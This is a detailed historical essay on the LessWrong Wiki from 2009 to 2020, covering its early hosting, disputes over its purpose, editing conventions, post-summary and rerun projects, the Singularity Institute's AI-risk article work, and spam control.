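# The original LessWrong Wiki, 2009 to 2020

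## How the wiki was set up in 2009, and the argument over its purpose

The LessWrong Wiki was a reference site that volunteers wrote to accompany LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. It ran on MediaWiki, the open-source software that runs Wikipedia. A typical page explained one idea in a few lines and then listed the blog posts that argued for it. Work on the wiki began in spring 2009. In 2020 its contents moved into a rebuilt LessWrong, and a notice on the old site's front page now calls it "a historical artifact".

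LessWrong's predecessor, a group blog called Overcoming Bias, started in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI safety, as its principal contributors, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) describes the blog's general theme as how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases. Yudkowsky wrote long series of daily posts there, grouped by theme and meant to be read in order, which readers called the Sequences.

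In early 2009 Yudkowsky left for a new site, LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice started, a test version went live on 26 February and posting opened on 5 March. The site's first incarnation, LessWrong 1.0, used code from Reddit, so readers voted posts and comments up or down. Editors also "promoted" posts they thought substantial and well argued, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong* entry. In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky gave the blog's purpose as "refining the art of human rationality".

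Newcomers in those first weeks joined a discussion that was already under way. Regulars had followed Overcoming Bias for years and took for granted essays that were still on the old site. Paul Crowley, a regular who posted as ciphergoth, illustrated the problem with a parody in *Rationalist wiki, redux* (2009), asking whether readers who one-box, and who defect in the "True Prisoner's Dilemma", do so only out of a "cached thought". To one-box is to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a near-perfect predictor. A cached thought is an opinion repeated from memory without fresh reasoning. The same sentence also includes a Japanese motto of Yudkowsky's, roughly "I want to become stronger". These references were not especially difficult, but newcomers needed someone to explain them.

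### Three hosts in a month

A user called badger made the first attempt at a wiki, announcing a small site in *Rationalist Wiki* (2009) on 6 April 2009. It used TiddlyWiki, a program that keeps an entire wiki in one file. Anyone could save changes by typing a shared password, "omega", the name of the predictor in LessWrong's version of Newcomb's problem. badger knew TiddlyWiki from personal projects but claimed no expertise in wiki software, and said from the start that it would not work in the long term, though it might do for a beginner's guide until something better came along.

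The program was barely adequate for that purpose. The user SoullessAutomaton expanded one of the short entries and then couldn't find a way to see the previous version. badger replied that the program kept backups of the whole site but didn't track revisions to individual entries. There was therefore no good way to repair a single bad edit. SoullessAutomaton also worried about two people changing the same entry at once, and another commenter warned that the single file would grow quickly.

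Yudkowsky was friendly but a little wary. An earlier wiki of his had "sorta petered out", and he wanted wiki pages with threaded comments and votes, which no available software provided. He also asked whether anyone could export the text if LessWrong later wanted to make the wiki official. Anna Salamon, who occasionally wrote for the blog, asked whether to start adding material or wait for better software. He told her to go ahead, since at worst people could copy the text over by hand.

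Crowley thought TiddlyWiki was not "up to the job" and first considered installing MediaWiki on a private server later that week, but a request to Wikia, a commercial wiki host, turned out to be faster. MediaWiki kept a history for every page and could display mathematical notation, and Crowley expected it to handle practically anything the community might want. By 7 April, when the site was less than 15 hours old, it had more than 20 articles by five authors, according to *What isn't the wiki for?* (Crowley, 2009).

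Wikia's drawback was its user names. Accounts were shared across every wiki the company hosted, so a name taken on one was unavailable on all the others. badger had to register as "BJR". A user called gjm also found that name taken, and disliked having to give personal information to sign up. Crowley had offered to resolve such clashes, but discovered that a Wikia administrator could not, and concluded under *Rationalist wiki, redux* that LessWrong should host the wiki itself as soon as possible. Yudkowsky asked again about getting the data out, and this time the answer was simple, because MediaWiki has an export page.

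The temporary site lasted about a month. In *Proposal*, posted on 22 April, Yudkowsky (2009) called getting the wiki off its "foreign host" the first priority. In the comments, one reader complained that neither the homepage nor the About page linked to the wiki. Another user, thomblake, replied that the omission was deliberate because the official wiki did not exist yet and people disagreed about how much to use the temporary one. The user badger suggested that addresses under lesswrong.com forward to Wikia in the meantime, so that nobody would have to change the links later.

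The wiki moved from Wikia to wiki.lesswrong.com on 6 May 2009, the date LessWrong's archive gives for Yudkowsky's short post "Wiki.lesswrong.com Is Live". In it, he announced that the new site already held the Wikia articles. Contributors had to register again because the wiki's accounts were separate from the blog's.

The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the wiki's creation to 12 March 2009, citing the revision history of the wiki's front page. But that page counts its articles "since April 2009", and badger's post of 6 April describes a wiki as something people had suggested but nobody had yet built. The timeline does not explain the earlier date. The April posts are better evidence because the people setting up the wiki wrote them as they did it.

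### A glossary, or a list of open problems

Crowley saw the wiki mainly as a glossary that would give newcomers "a fighting chance" of following the blog. Most of Crowley's 7 April post covered what to keep out. Crowley argued that discussion belonged on LessWrong, which had voting and threads. New ideas belonged there too, because a blog post clearly carries one author's name, while a wiki page looks like a collective conclusion. Anything Wikipedia would accept should go there instead, because a single biography of Yudkowsky that everyone edits would be better than two that drift apart.

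Crowley left the detail of Newcomb's problem to Wikipedia's article and added a template that linked to it. The LessWrong page kept the local vocabulary, such as "Omega", and a list of relevant posts. Wikipedia's editors might well have removed such a list, because they do not want articles to turn into collections of links.

A commenter under *Rationalist wiki, redux* thought this narrower job didn't need a wiki, and that a single page of links to the old posts and to Wikipedia would be enough. One reply was that each post gives one author's angle on one aspect of a subject, so an article drawing several together could be useful even if it contained nothing new. Another was that sorting the posts was too much work for one page, and that the two blogs were hard to navigate even for someone who had read Overcoming Bias from the beginning.

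Salamon wanted the wiki to be more than a glossary, and in her reply to Crowley she listed three aims: a landing page for newcomers, a review of what the community had worked out so far, and a list of open problems and articles that someone should write. Crowley accepted the first two. Judging by how long she defended it, Salamon cared most about the third. She feared that without some shared agenda LessWrong's posts would resemble "a succession of randomly entertaining newspaper articles", which nobody would care about afterwards. She had already drafted an index arranged by question, where each question would lead to the progress made on it and the remaining gaps.

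Crowley objected that good articles come from people who feel a need to write them, and seldom from people who pick a title off a list. He suggested that Salamon keep her list among her personal pages. She answered that a list of her own opinions would defeat the purpose, which was to show occasional authors like her what puzzled the community as a whole. Kaj Sotala, another regular, pointed out that a list that rarely produces a good article is still better than no list, and that beginners might welcome ready-made topics. ChrisHibbert doubted that beginners were relevant, because people had to earn votes on their comments before they could post, and by then they would know what interested the community.

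Crowley then asked how the editors would ever agree on what had *not* been written. Salamon proposed borrowing Wikipedia's neutrality policy. A page could report that many people had asked for techniques against procrastination, or that commenters agreed on three points about a puzzle and disputed a fourth. That seems a good answer, because editors can describe a disagreement without settling it.

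Salamon also held a poll by posting a "yes" and a "no" comment for people to vote up. "Yes" finished ahead, five points to one, but Sotala noticed votes disappearing and Crowley advised against trusting the result. Salamon asked whether Crowley was objecting as one contributor among many or ruling as the site's administrator. He stepped aside, writing that he remained unconvinced but would see "what gets built". Meanwhile, badger offered a compromise in which each topic would have two pages, a short neutral entry and a more conversational study guide. Salamon was unsure what the neutral entries were for and objected to the name "study guide". She thought it suggested something for beginners only, and she wanted the same page to show established members where the gaps were.

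### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky's post of 22 April changed the argument, partly because he had written, by one commenter's guess, about 80 percent of the text the wiki was likely to quote. He now saw the wiki as "a missing piece falling into place", and he proposed a strict division of labour.

In this scheme, a concept page opens with a definition or summary, normally no longer than one screen. Links to blog posts follow, each with a sentence or two on why the post is relevant, and then references to outside discussions. Original arguments go on the blog, where readers can vote and comment. When a new post relies on an established idea, its author links to the concept page instead of the older post. Yudkowsky allowed exceptions, such as when an author wants to discuss one step of an argument or something that happened in a particular thread. The wiki could also hold projects that needed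 many editors, such as a chronological list of all posts with one-sentence summaries. badger had already begun one, citing among others the blogger Rob Zahra, who had set out on 10 April to summarize each of Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts in one sentence (Zahra, 2009).

The model for the wiki was TV Tropes, a wiki about the recurring devices of fiction. Its readers go from a short, funny account of a device to the shows that use it, then to the other devices in those shows, and can spend a whole evening doing so. Yudkowsky wanted readers to move back and forth between concept pages and posts in the same way. He thought the result could be even more addictive for curious people, because they would not feel they were wasting time.

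A self-described TV Tropes obsessive, trimeta, objected to the comparison, saying that people open one more tab on that site because they know the page will be short, while LessWrong posts were long. Yudkowsky replied that the concept page was the "short bite of joy" and the post a long one. His reply explains why people might browse the wiki, but it is a weaker answer to trimeta's worry about whether they would go on to the blog.

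In the comment with the most votes, a writer whose name no longer appears made an argument that Yudkowsky had missed. A blog post can link only to posts that already exist, but if it links to a wiki page about a half-understood concept, readers can follow that link to later posts on the concept, as long as someone adds them to the page. The original post then becomes more useful without anyone editing it. Programmers call this indirection, which means referring to a thing through an intermediate entry so that you can update the entry without changing everything that points to it.

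Yudkowsky liked having concept pages on the wiki that linked to blog posts, but he didn't want another page in between. PeerInfinity, a prolific volunteer, offered to write a script that would create a wiki page for every blog post, with tags that software could use to map which posts depended on which. MrHen added that such pages would let editors sort essays into categories no matter which site hosted them. Yudkowsky asked them not to do it, because if readers had to go from a concept page to a page about a post before reaching the post itself, they would "spend more time on the Wiki and less time on the blog". Two weeks earlier, Crowley had expressed nearly the opposite hope, that in a year's time he could send interested strangers to the wiki rather than to LessWrong.

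### Where the substance should live

Vladimir Nesov, who commented throughout the thread, disagreed with the proposal more deeply. A user called kurige had compared it to Intellipedia, the internal wiki of the American intelligence agencies, and quoted a paper in which the wiki holds agreed "corporate knowledge" while blogs stay personal and quick. kurige called the arrangement a huge success, though the quoted passage describes only the purpose of each half and gives no results. Nesov accepted the comparison but drew a conclusion from it that Yudkowsky had not. He argued that the wiki should grow into "a thing in itself", with editors gradually turning the content of posts into full articles. It would summarise research done on the blog, much as Wikipedia summarises research done all over the world. Each article would open with a summary of a few sentences, followed by an introduction of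 a couple of paragraphs and then the details, so that a reader could stop at any level.

Other commenters gave the best reason for this, which concerned how blog posts age. thomblake argued that authors should leave a post alone once people have commented on it, because it has become part of a historical record. Steve Rayhawk explained why posts are hard to improve. Nobody can merge or split old posts, and only the original author can edit them, so a person who sees how to explain an idea slightly better has to write a new post that mostly repeats the old one. Few will bother to do that for a small improvement that would take five minutes on a wiki.

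Yudkowsky answered only that short definitions on the wiki and long arguments on the blog had been "the whole point". "Then I disagree," thomblake replied, adding that the two might mean different things by "short" and "long". Under the proposal, a concept page could give an argument "if it can be put really briefly", so they had some room to agree. But Yudkowsky did not reply to Rayhawk's point about small improvements. Full articles would also have raised a question of permission, since editors would be rewriting other people's prose. For that reason, one user, MBlume, put all his LessWrong writing under a Creative Commons licence, and two others placed theirs in the public domain.

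Most of this assumed readers who were already on LessWrong. newerspeak, who had been building a start-up around online discussion, thought that was too narrow and wanted part of the wiki to serve anyone interested in reasoning and debate. Useful free material was the best recruiting tool, newerspeak argued, and what existed elsewhere was "arid". newerspeak also admired TV Tropes, but for its effect on outsiders, who follow a link from an unrelated argument and leave days later knowing far more about storytelling. newerspeak would consider the wiki a success when commenters on sites like Hacker News cited it to end disputes, as they already cited the fact-checking site Snopes. On 7 April another commenter, Annoyance, had asked for a similar resource, a rationality counterpart to the talk.origins archive, which lists creationist claims alongside the evidence against them. Nesov agreed that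 the wiki should be aimed at outsiders, and said it would then have to compete with Wikipedia and everything else in print, with no special standing from its connection to the blog.

The disagreement carried over to wiki.lesswrong.com when it opened in May. SoullessAutomaton imagined LessWrong in three years, with posts by dozens of authors in no common style, and asked where a new reader would start. The same thread included the argument that if posts were like journal articles, the wiki should be like a textbook, and minimal definitions with links would not be enough. Somebody else replied that the blog could fill that gap with review articles and tutorials.

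Yudkowsky had already taken a side in his announcement. He linked to his 22 April proposal as the suggested guidelines for using the wiki, and hinted that somebody should copy them there.

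## How the wiki defined terms and indexed the Sequences

Editors worked Yudkowsky's guidelines into the LessWrong Wiki's *Help:Style Guide*, alongside Crowley's advice to leave to Wikipedia whatever it did better. The guide's one line on the dispute over short and full articles follows Yudkowsky, describing a typical article as short with only a few references. The rest is mostly practical and covers what goes on a page, in what order and under what title.

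### What went on a concept page

A concept page had up to five sections below its definition. "Primary article" held the one post or outside work to read first, if there was an obvious choice. "Blog posts" listed other posts, but only those from Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. "References" covered material from elsewhere, including essays on other blogs, however relevant. "See also" listed related entries, and footnotes came last.

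Yudkowsky wanted a short description beside each post. The guide's example, for his essay "The Martial Art of Rationality", is "Basic introduction of the metaphor and some of its consequences". If a page collected too many posts, editors had to split it into narrower entries so that readers could still find their way around, though the guide sets no maximum number of posts.

The LessWrong Wiki's front page used Wikipedia's term "notability" for its admission standard but defined it differently. A concept qualified once a promoted post had discussed it and a later post, promoted or not, had referred to it. Anything newer belonged on the blog. The standard tested whether people used an idea and had little to do with whether the idea was right. The same person could write both posts, which made the standard easier for some authors to meet. Yudkowsky, who wrote most of the early material, could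 qualify a term on his own.

badger had suggested a different test in April 2009, in the comments on Crowley's post. The wiki should explain any word that a person with some background in mathematics, psychology, economics or philosophy would not recognise. Standard topics could have entries too if they mattered to the blog, but badger wanted those to resemble dictionary entries and to send readers to Wikipedia or the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the rest. The LessWrong Wiki's *Categories* page shows how editors later sorted the results. "Jargon" is only one heading there, beside others for biases, fallacies, techniques, theorems, and "theses" that people had argued at length on the blog.

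Titles were a small but persistent nuisance because MediaWiki treats upper-case and lower-case letters as different characters. The wiki's editors could not turn this off, so a link with one wrong capital missed its page. Spaces also mattered, and "Paper clip maximizer" and "Paperclip maximizer" were separate titles for one idea, a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips. The solution was to create redirects, pages that send the reader to the correct title. LessWrong needed many of them because wiki titles capitalized only the first word, while links to blog posts kept each post's own capitals. A post called "Mind Projection Fallacy" would have an entry called "Mind projection fallacy".

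### One entry: Newcomb's problem

Crowley's description makes the earliest Newcomb entry, from April 2009, sound like little more than local vocabulary and a list of links. The LessWrong Wiki's *Newcomb's problem* is fuller. In it, a superintelligence called Omega shows you two boxes and lets you take either box A alone or both. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only box A, and nothing otherwise. Omega has played many times and has never been wrong. The entry then defines "Omega", "one-box" and "two-box" (to take both boxes).

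The next paragraph, which an editor paraphrased from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, explains why the problem is hard. People have two intuitions about decisions that rarely conflict in ordinary life. One is to do whatever the evidence suggests will be followed by the best result. This favours one-boxing, since people who take both boxes find box A empty. The other is to act only where your action changes something. Omega has already filled box A or left it empty, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only box A.

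The entry also answers the common objection that nothing like Omega could exist by replacing Omega with a skilled psychologist who predicts people correctly 65 percent of the time. It doesn't calculate the average payoffs, but if the psychologist is equally accurate about both kinds of player, one-boxers receive $650,000 on average and two-boxers $351,000. One-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. A committed two-boxer would still reply that the money is already in the box or not, so the original disagreement remains even without a superintelligence.

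The entry on Newcomb's problem doesn't explain who Newcomb was, where the problem first appeared in print, or how philosophers have divided over it, which editors left to Wikipedia. It lists five posts and links automatically to everything on the blog tagged "newcomb". None of the five has the description that the style guide called for. Three are listed with their authors' names, but the two by Yudkowsky are not. This fits a suggestion from the wiki's first days, when a commenter under Crowley's post "half seriously" considered naming authors only if they were not Yudkowsky.

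The entry also reversed the box labels used in Yudkowsky's post, the first on the list. In the post, box A holds the thousand dollars and box B may hold the million, so readers who went from the entry to the post had to swap the boxes. The later text of the LessWrong Wiki's *Newcomb's Problem* quotes the post directly, which removes the mismatch.

Omega also had an entry. The version on today's site compares Omega to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that could calculate the entire future from the present. Some thought experiments make Omega a perfect predictor and others an almost perfect one. The difference can matter because, if the predictor cannot be wrong, it may be unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if you had surprised it.

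### Other jargon

Some of the vocabulary came from outside LessWrong. Psychologists already used "correspondence bias", also known as the fundamental attribution error, for the habit of explaining people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. "Akrasia" is a Greek philosophical term for weakness of will, which LessWrong users mostly used when discussing procrastination.

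Other terms were new labels for familiar ideas. The user Alicorn wrote a series on "luminosity", which the LessWrong Wiki defines as self-awareness, or being in a state of mind and knowing that you are in it. A newcomer who looked the word up elsewhere would mostly have found astronomy, so the wiki was more useful for this term than for akrasia.

Yudkowsky coined the term "applause lights" for words such as "democracy" or "freedom". Nobody disapproves of these words, so a speaker can use them to signal agreement and dismiss a difficult problem. According to *2007 Articles/Summaries*, a page that the volunteer John Maxwell created, the phrase "balancing risks and opportunities" is an applause light if no specifics follow it.

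### The index of the Sequences

Concept pages helped readers who had come across an unfamiliar word. For those who didn't know where to begin, the front page's first recommendation was the index of the Sequences.

About half of Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009 belonged to a named sequence, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Original Sequences*, which keeps the old lists. Four sequences counted as "core": "Reductionism", "Map and Territory", "How to Actually Change Your Mind" and "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions". The index also divided sequences into "major" and "minor" by length, not importance. Within a sequence, bold type marked the more important essays, italics marked the less important ones, and indentation marked a tangent or an elaboration of the previous essay.

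The wiki grouped the essays by theme rather than in the order Yudkowsky wrote them. "How to Actually Change Your Mind" drew on essays from almost the whole archive and had eight parts, with titles such as "Against Rationalization" and "Letting Go". Some essays appeared more than once. "Your Strength as a Rationalist" was in two of the core sequences, and "Lonely Dissent" was in two parts of a single sequence.

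Individual sequences also had wiki pages. The LessWrong Wiki's *Reductionism Sequence* gives the dates of the main run, 8 March to 5 April 2008, and names two earlier sequences that contain prerequisite posts. It then separates the main run from two subsequences, one on philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness.

Other editors had been changing the links in the main index, apparently for consistency, so that readers reached a wiki page for a sequence before Yudkowsky's own guide to it on the blog. He reversed those edits on 10 December 2009 and explained why in the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Sequences* (2009). He wrote that the index was probably the wiki's most important page and that new readers should see something interesting as fast as possible. He mentioned unnamed user interface studies in which one extra click significantly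 reduced participation, and added, "I designed the page the way it is for a reason." In April he had objected to wiki pages for individual posts on much the same grounds.

However, LessWrong's software used the extra wiki pages in a way that readers could not see. By 2010 it showed navigation links on posts, and it read each sequence's wiki page to find out which posts belonged to that sequence. A volunteer's edit to the wiki could therefore change the navigation on the blog. On 13 August 2010 a user called Matt told Yudkowsky that his layout was "causing problems" and pasted in a report from the site's issue tracker. The index linked straight to a blog post for the quantum physics sequence, and the person reporting the fault assumed that the sequence had no wiki page. They said this was why one of its posts, "Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity", had no sequence links.

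Nesov answered about four hours later that the page did exist. The index did not link to it, because Yudkowsky's post included abstracts and the wiki page didn't. The same was true of the fun theory sequence, which was about what a much better future might be like. If Nesov was right, the two aims did not conflict, since the software could use a page that no reader visited. But nobody on the talk page explained why the links were missing. The surviving list for the quantum physics sequence does not include that post, so perhaps nobody ever entered it.

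Many readers did not know about the navigation links. In the comments on *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (2011), one reader complained of not knowing which post came next after finishing an exciting one, and asked for a "next" button. Somebody replied that there was one behind a control labelled "Article Navigation", which the reader had not noticed in ten months of visiting the site. Another commenter had had the same trouble and was delighted by the reply.

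The index could also confuse people about where to start. In January 2011 a user called Document pointed out that "Map and Territory" was described as introductory, even though the index also had a warning that nothing else on the site would make much sense without "Mysterious Answers" and "Reductionism". Another note on the talk page recommended a chronological list as a more exciting way to start. Document also added links to e-book versions under each heading. Nesov removed them ten days later because they seemed redundant and interrupted the text, though he admitted he had not checked whether any were new. After 2015 editors rebuilt the index around *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an e-book of the essays in six parts, and advised newcomers to begin with it.

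### Summaries of every post

The projects Yudkowsky approved in April 2009 included a chronological list of posts with short summaries. Volunteers kept a page for each year, and *Article Summaries* credits PeerInfinity first among the people who combined the yearly pages into one list.

PeerInfinity had not been keen on the summaries at first. In July 2009, Nesov wrote on the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Less Wrong/2006 Articles/Summaries* that he doubted their worth and that people would do better to expand the wiki's unfinished entries. PeerInfinity agreed, and recommended filling in another set of tables, which matched each post to the concepts it introduced or discussed. The wiki's *All Articles* table, for example, links "The Modesty Argument" to entries on modesty and on Aumann's agreement theorem, a result about when rational people can disagree. Once these tables were filled in, editors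 could create any missing concept pages. PeerInfinity was also considering a script to check that the tables and the concept pages matched.

Another volunteer, steven0461, explained that the summaries had started because some people mistakenly believed Yudkowsky would have to write them himself if nobody else did. Maxwell tried to end the rumour in August by posting part of an email from Yudkowsky in the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries* (2009). Yudkowsky saw a case for summarising each post in a few sentences, to help new readers and to remind old ones where they had read something. But he thought it most important to summarise *concepts*, and he wanted somebody to edit the old posts to link back to the concept pages, which only an administrator could do.

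The volunteers continued anyway. On the same talk page, Maxwell estimated that about 30 percent of his summaries were a single sentence and asked whether that was enough. Tyrrell McAllister replied in June 2011, almost two years later, that it was not. McAllister aimed for four or five sentences, roughly one for each main thesis and supporting argument, and kept every summary under 70 words. SilasBarta, another contributor, couldn't keep to 70 words but promised to try to be briefer.

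Since nobody had set a standard, the lists often kept several versions of a summary. The LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* has two for the post "I don't know". One gives the post's conclusion, that you may use the phrase in conversation but should still have a probability in mind. The other mainly notes that the post is an edited instant-messaging conversation about the phrase. The first is far more useful for deciding what to believe, though the second might help someone find a half-remembered post. "The Martial Art of Rationality" has three versions, one of which matches the description in the style guide's example word for word.

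### The Sequence Reruns

The summaries found a regular use in April 2011, when Alexandros and Unnamed (2011), in *New Less Wrong feature rerunning the sequences*, proposed rereading Yudkowsky's old posts at one a day. They counted 702, enough for almost two years. Each day a volunteer would start a new discussion with a link to the old post and the wiki's one-paragraph summary. The organisers hoped this would feel like following a live blog, and that more people would comment if they were all reading the same post at once.

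Anyone could post the day's rerun. The instructions had eight blanks, including the title, the original date and the summary, and the organisers expected the job to take no more than five minutes. If the wiki offered several summaries, the volunteer picked the best. The post also linked to the wiki page the summary came from.

But when the project began, the wiki had summaries for the first 28 posts and lacked them for many later ones. Some of the existing summaries were poor, and one organiser thought these were worse in one respect than missing ones, because they were harder to spot. Contributors also had to paste each new summary into both the list for the year and the page for the sequence. They got little recognition, since a wiki page does not show who wrote which sentence. One volunteer began signing summaries, conceding that this cluttered the page but arguing that credit was "a great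 motivator".

*Summarizing the Sequences Proposal* listed 32 posts without summaries, the first of them due for a rerun in early August 2011, and proposed that people claim about five at a time to summarize. In return they would get karma, the score that users earned from other people's votes. A user called KPier took the first six and finished them. The surviving list marks no other batch as claimed. Somebody suggested an online "work party" to summarize the rest.

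A volunteer named MinibearRex wrote summaries directly into several reruns when the wiki had none, and another user then copied them to the wiki. One commenter later wrote that, thanks to MinibearRex and others, every post in the Sequences was getting a summary. That may be roughly what happened, but the revision histories do not give a total, and the combined list is still marked "in progress".

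The reruns lasted from 19 April 2011 to 11 May 2013, about two months longer than planned. Volunteers added some posts, including Hanson's side of a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how quickly AI might improve itself. The reruns prompted little discussion, but they gave volunteers a deadline for writing the wiki's missing summaries. One critic, writing when the project was less than a quarter done, called it "a real waste of bandwidth" and wanted it to stop, partly because it split the comments on each essay between two pages. A supporter replied that several people, including readers who never commented, had expressed thanks privately, and that the essays no longer provoked much argument because the community had largely accepted their ideas.

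## Who edited the wiki, and how it dealt with spam

The MediaWiki page history for a short LessWrong Wiki entry about admitting large mistakes shows that four people made its first nine edits. PeerInfinity created the entry around a quotation and edited it twice more. Vladimir Nesov made four edits, trimming a list of Yudkowsky's posts and later adding links. Zack M. Davis removed a byline, and a user called Grognor made one addition.

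Without totals for the whole site, nobody can say who did the most, but it is clearer what each person worked on. badger had set up the first wiki and begun the chronological list of posts. PeerInfinity created entries, filled in tables, and was one of several volunteers, including Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience, who summarized the blog's 2009 posts in *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*. Nesov tidied other people's work and undid changes he thought unhelpful. In the comments on PhilGoetz's *Who owns LessWrong?* (2011), wedrifid called Nesov "the wiki guy" and thought it quite proper for him to reverse an unsuitable edit. Gwern blocked spammers, which requires administrator powers on MediaWiki.

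John Maxwell, who had started the list of summaries for 2007, later looked after the wiki page where LessWrong described itself. LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]* has 47 revisions, and he made six of the last ten, between February 2014 and November 2015. In his last edit, he changed "a large, active website" to "an online community", with the note "Not so active anymore unfortunately :/". A user called Elo rewrote the page completely in February 2017. Chris Monteiro wrote LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* that October, so a few people were still adding to the wiki shortly after LessWrong had begun to move to new software.

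### Karma for posts, none for edits

When wiki.lesswrong.com opened in May 2009, one commenter thought many people would do more good by editing it than by writing another post or comment. The blog already had plenty for newcomers to read, while the wiki was "almost all stubs", or unfinished entries. Many people who couldn't write an excellent post could write a decent wiki entry.

The wiki struggled to attract editors because posts and comments earned karma and replies, while wiki edits earned neither. One commenter in the same thread admitted that commenting was more fun because it was social, "and yeah, the karma helps too". The commenter took this as weak evidence of a collective action problem, in which everyone benefits from work that no individual has much reason to do. The comment ended, "Then again, Wikipedia exists," but that comparison is not very reassuring, because Wikipedia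 can draw its editors from a tiny fraction of an enormous readership.

The thread produced a remedy that needed no new software. People who improved the wiki could describe their additions in a blog comment, which readers could vote on. The organisers of the 2011 summary-writing drive offered karma in much the same way. Another commenter wanted a field in each blog profile linking to the user's wiki page, which would at least have shown readers that the same person was active on both sites.

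### The Singularity Institute's articles

The one large organised effort came from outside the group of volunteers. In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed a separate wiki about the dangers of advanced AI. The institute had published papers on the subject, but most of the research existed only in the heads and private documents of a few people. Muehlhauser argued in *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012) that even a 65-page paper could not answer every objection that seemed obvious to some reader, and that linked articles would let readers go directly to the step they doubted.

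Only selected authors would write for this wiki, and experts would oversee the articles. Muehlhauser listed about 110 possible titles and estimated the cost at $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, and $30,000 for design and hosting. The total was $462,000, or a little over $4,000 an article.

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor known for work on decision theory, suggested that the institute instead spend the resources on writing up its unpublished ideas as posts or papers, encouraging more academics to study AI risk, and adding the missing topics to the existing LessWrong Wiki. He had noticed that Muehlhauser's writing projects tended to cover the basics and then stop before reaching the interesting part, and he did not want the institute to repeat this on a larger scale.

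Several commenters doubted that any new wiki would work. One pointed out that the internet is full of abandoned wikis and asked why anybody would spend an hour revising an article once the initial enthusiasm had passed. Muehlhauser answered that he would pay people, as he had "no hope" of managing with volunteers alone. He already had six to eight productive volunteers, but had learned that he could hardly tell from an excited email offering help whether the sender would do any work. Another commenter, who ran a private wiki at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, said it had not been a great success. He thought a dozen well-kept pages on LessWrong's wiki would be enough. "You might be right," Muehlhauser replied, adding that three people were already improving that wiki.

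Using LessWrong's wiki had drawbacks too. One commenter worried that a closer association might cause embarrassment, because the wiki's users could dismiss an academic's work in a way that the institute's staff could not risk. Another foresaw an edit war if somebody added criticism that the institute considered silly to the page on Yudkowsky. Someone in the same discussion suggested putting unpublished material directly on LessWrong's wiki and copying it to a separate site when it was complete enough. This would have relaxed the rule that new ideas went on the blog first, a change that person supported.

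The project's manager announced the results on 7 November 2012 in *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* and thanked eleven contributors by name. The team had updated more than 120 pages, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Some covered technical terms, such as "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, and "computing overhang", a surplus of computing power that new software could suddenly use. Others covered Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and arguments for and against expecting human-level AI.

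At least some of this work was probably paid. Muehlhauser had listed improving the wiki as a job for the institute's remote researchers, whose pay started at $14 an hour. But the manager's list of thanks did not separate employees from volunteers, and it included Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

The manager had put content ahead of presentation, and hoped that LessWrong's users would correct the remaining faults of grammar and style. One reader asked whether anybody was checking that these corrections didn't make the pages less accurate. Another posted a list of twelve more articles to write or expand. AlexMennen wrote seven of them and D_Malik one, so a specific request could still attract volunteers. The team saw its work as preparation for the more ambitious wiki that Muehlhauser had proposed, but years later a reader of his proposal asked why nobody had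 built it.

### Spam and registration

The wiki had its own accounts, so people could edit it without any karma on the blog, which made editing easy for newcomers and spammers alike. In *Wiki edits by spambots*, posted on 30 May, Desrtopa (2011) reported that at least one bot seemed to be editing the wiki and asked whether a karma requirement would stop it. gjm thought this understated the problem and that bots now made almost all the edits. This was an impression rather than a count, and volunteers were still adding summaries for the Sequence Reruns that spring.

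wedrifid replied that a karma requirement was possible but would take a bit of work because the wiki and the blog had separate accounts. AdeleneDawner suggested a program with access to the blog's list of users. It would approve a request for a wiki account only if LessWrong had an account with the same name, the same email address and at least one point of karma. Even one point would have been hard for bots to get. Administrators would still have had to remove the existing bot accounts by hand.

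In the meantime, administrators blocked spammers one at a time and sometimes blocked other people by accident. One LessWrong user who tried to register on the wiki was told that Gwern had blocked account creation from the address 10.254.182.117. Addresses beginning with 10 are reserved for private networks, so this one could not be an outside visitor's. The user guessed that it belonged to a machine that relayed every visitor's requests to the wiki, so blocking it would stop all registrations. Gwern apparently removed the block soon afterwards. Another commenter supposed that administrators were blocking freely because so many spammers were creating accounts and so few other people used the wiki.

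The Singularity Institute's team had a similar problem in 2012, when automatic bans meant for spammers blocked its own editors. The wiki may still have been confusing one visitor's address with another's. In the announcement's comments, a team member thanked a volunteer who had helped sort out the bans and who checked the wiki for spam every day.

Muehlhauser's budget did not include time for this work. A commenter on his proposal spent 5 to 15 minutes a day removing spam from the LessWrong Wiki and undoing automatic blocks on innocent people. The commenter put the total at about three hours a month, though 15 minutes a day would come to more than seven. This was the wiki's most regular supervision, but the commenter did not try to review edits by regular users.

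A commenter on the November announcement proposed stopping spammers from registering at all by using a CAPTCHA, a test that people can pass and programs usually can't. The answer would be something "only a genuine Less Wronger would know". This would also have kept some newcomers from editing, but they could have found the answer by reading the site. The commenter did not know how to set up a CAPTCHA and asked for help.

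LessWrong's developers later made it easier for the blog's users to join the wiki. One of them, jackk, added a feature that sent people a private message about opening a wiki account, to encourage participation. At first the link in the message went to the wrong place. Some users who did find the form saw it flash "submitting" and then nothing, and jackk advised them to check that they had a validated email address. Later, a LessWrong login also worked on the wiki after about 24 hours.

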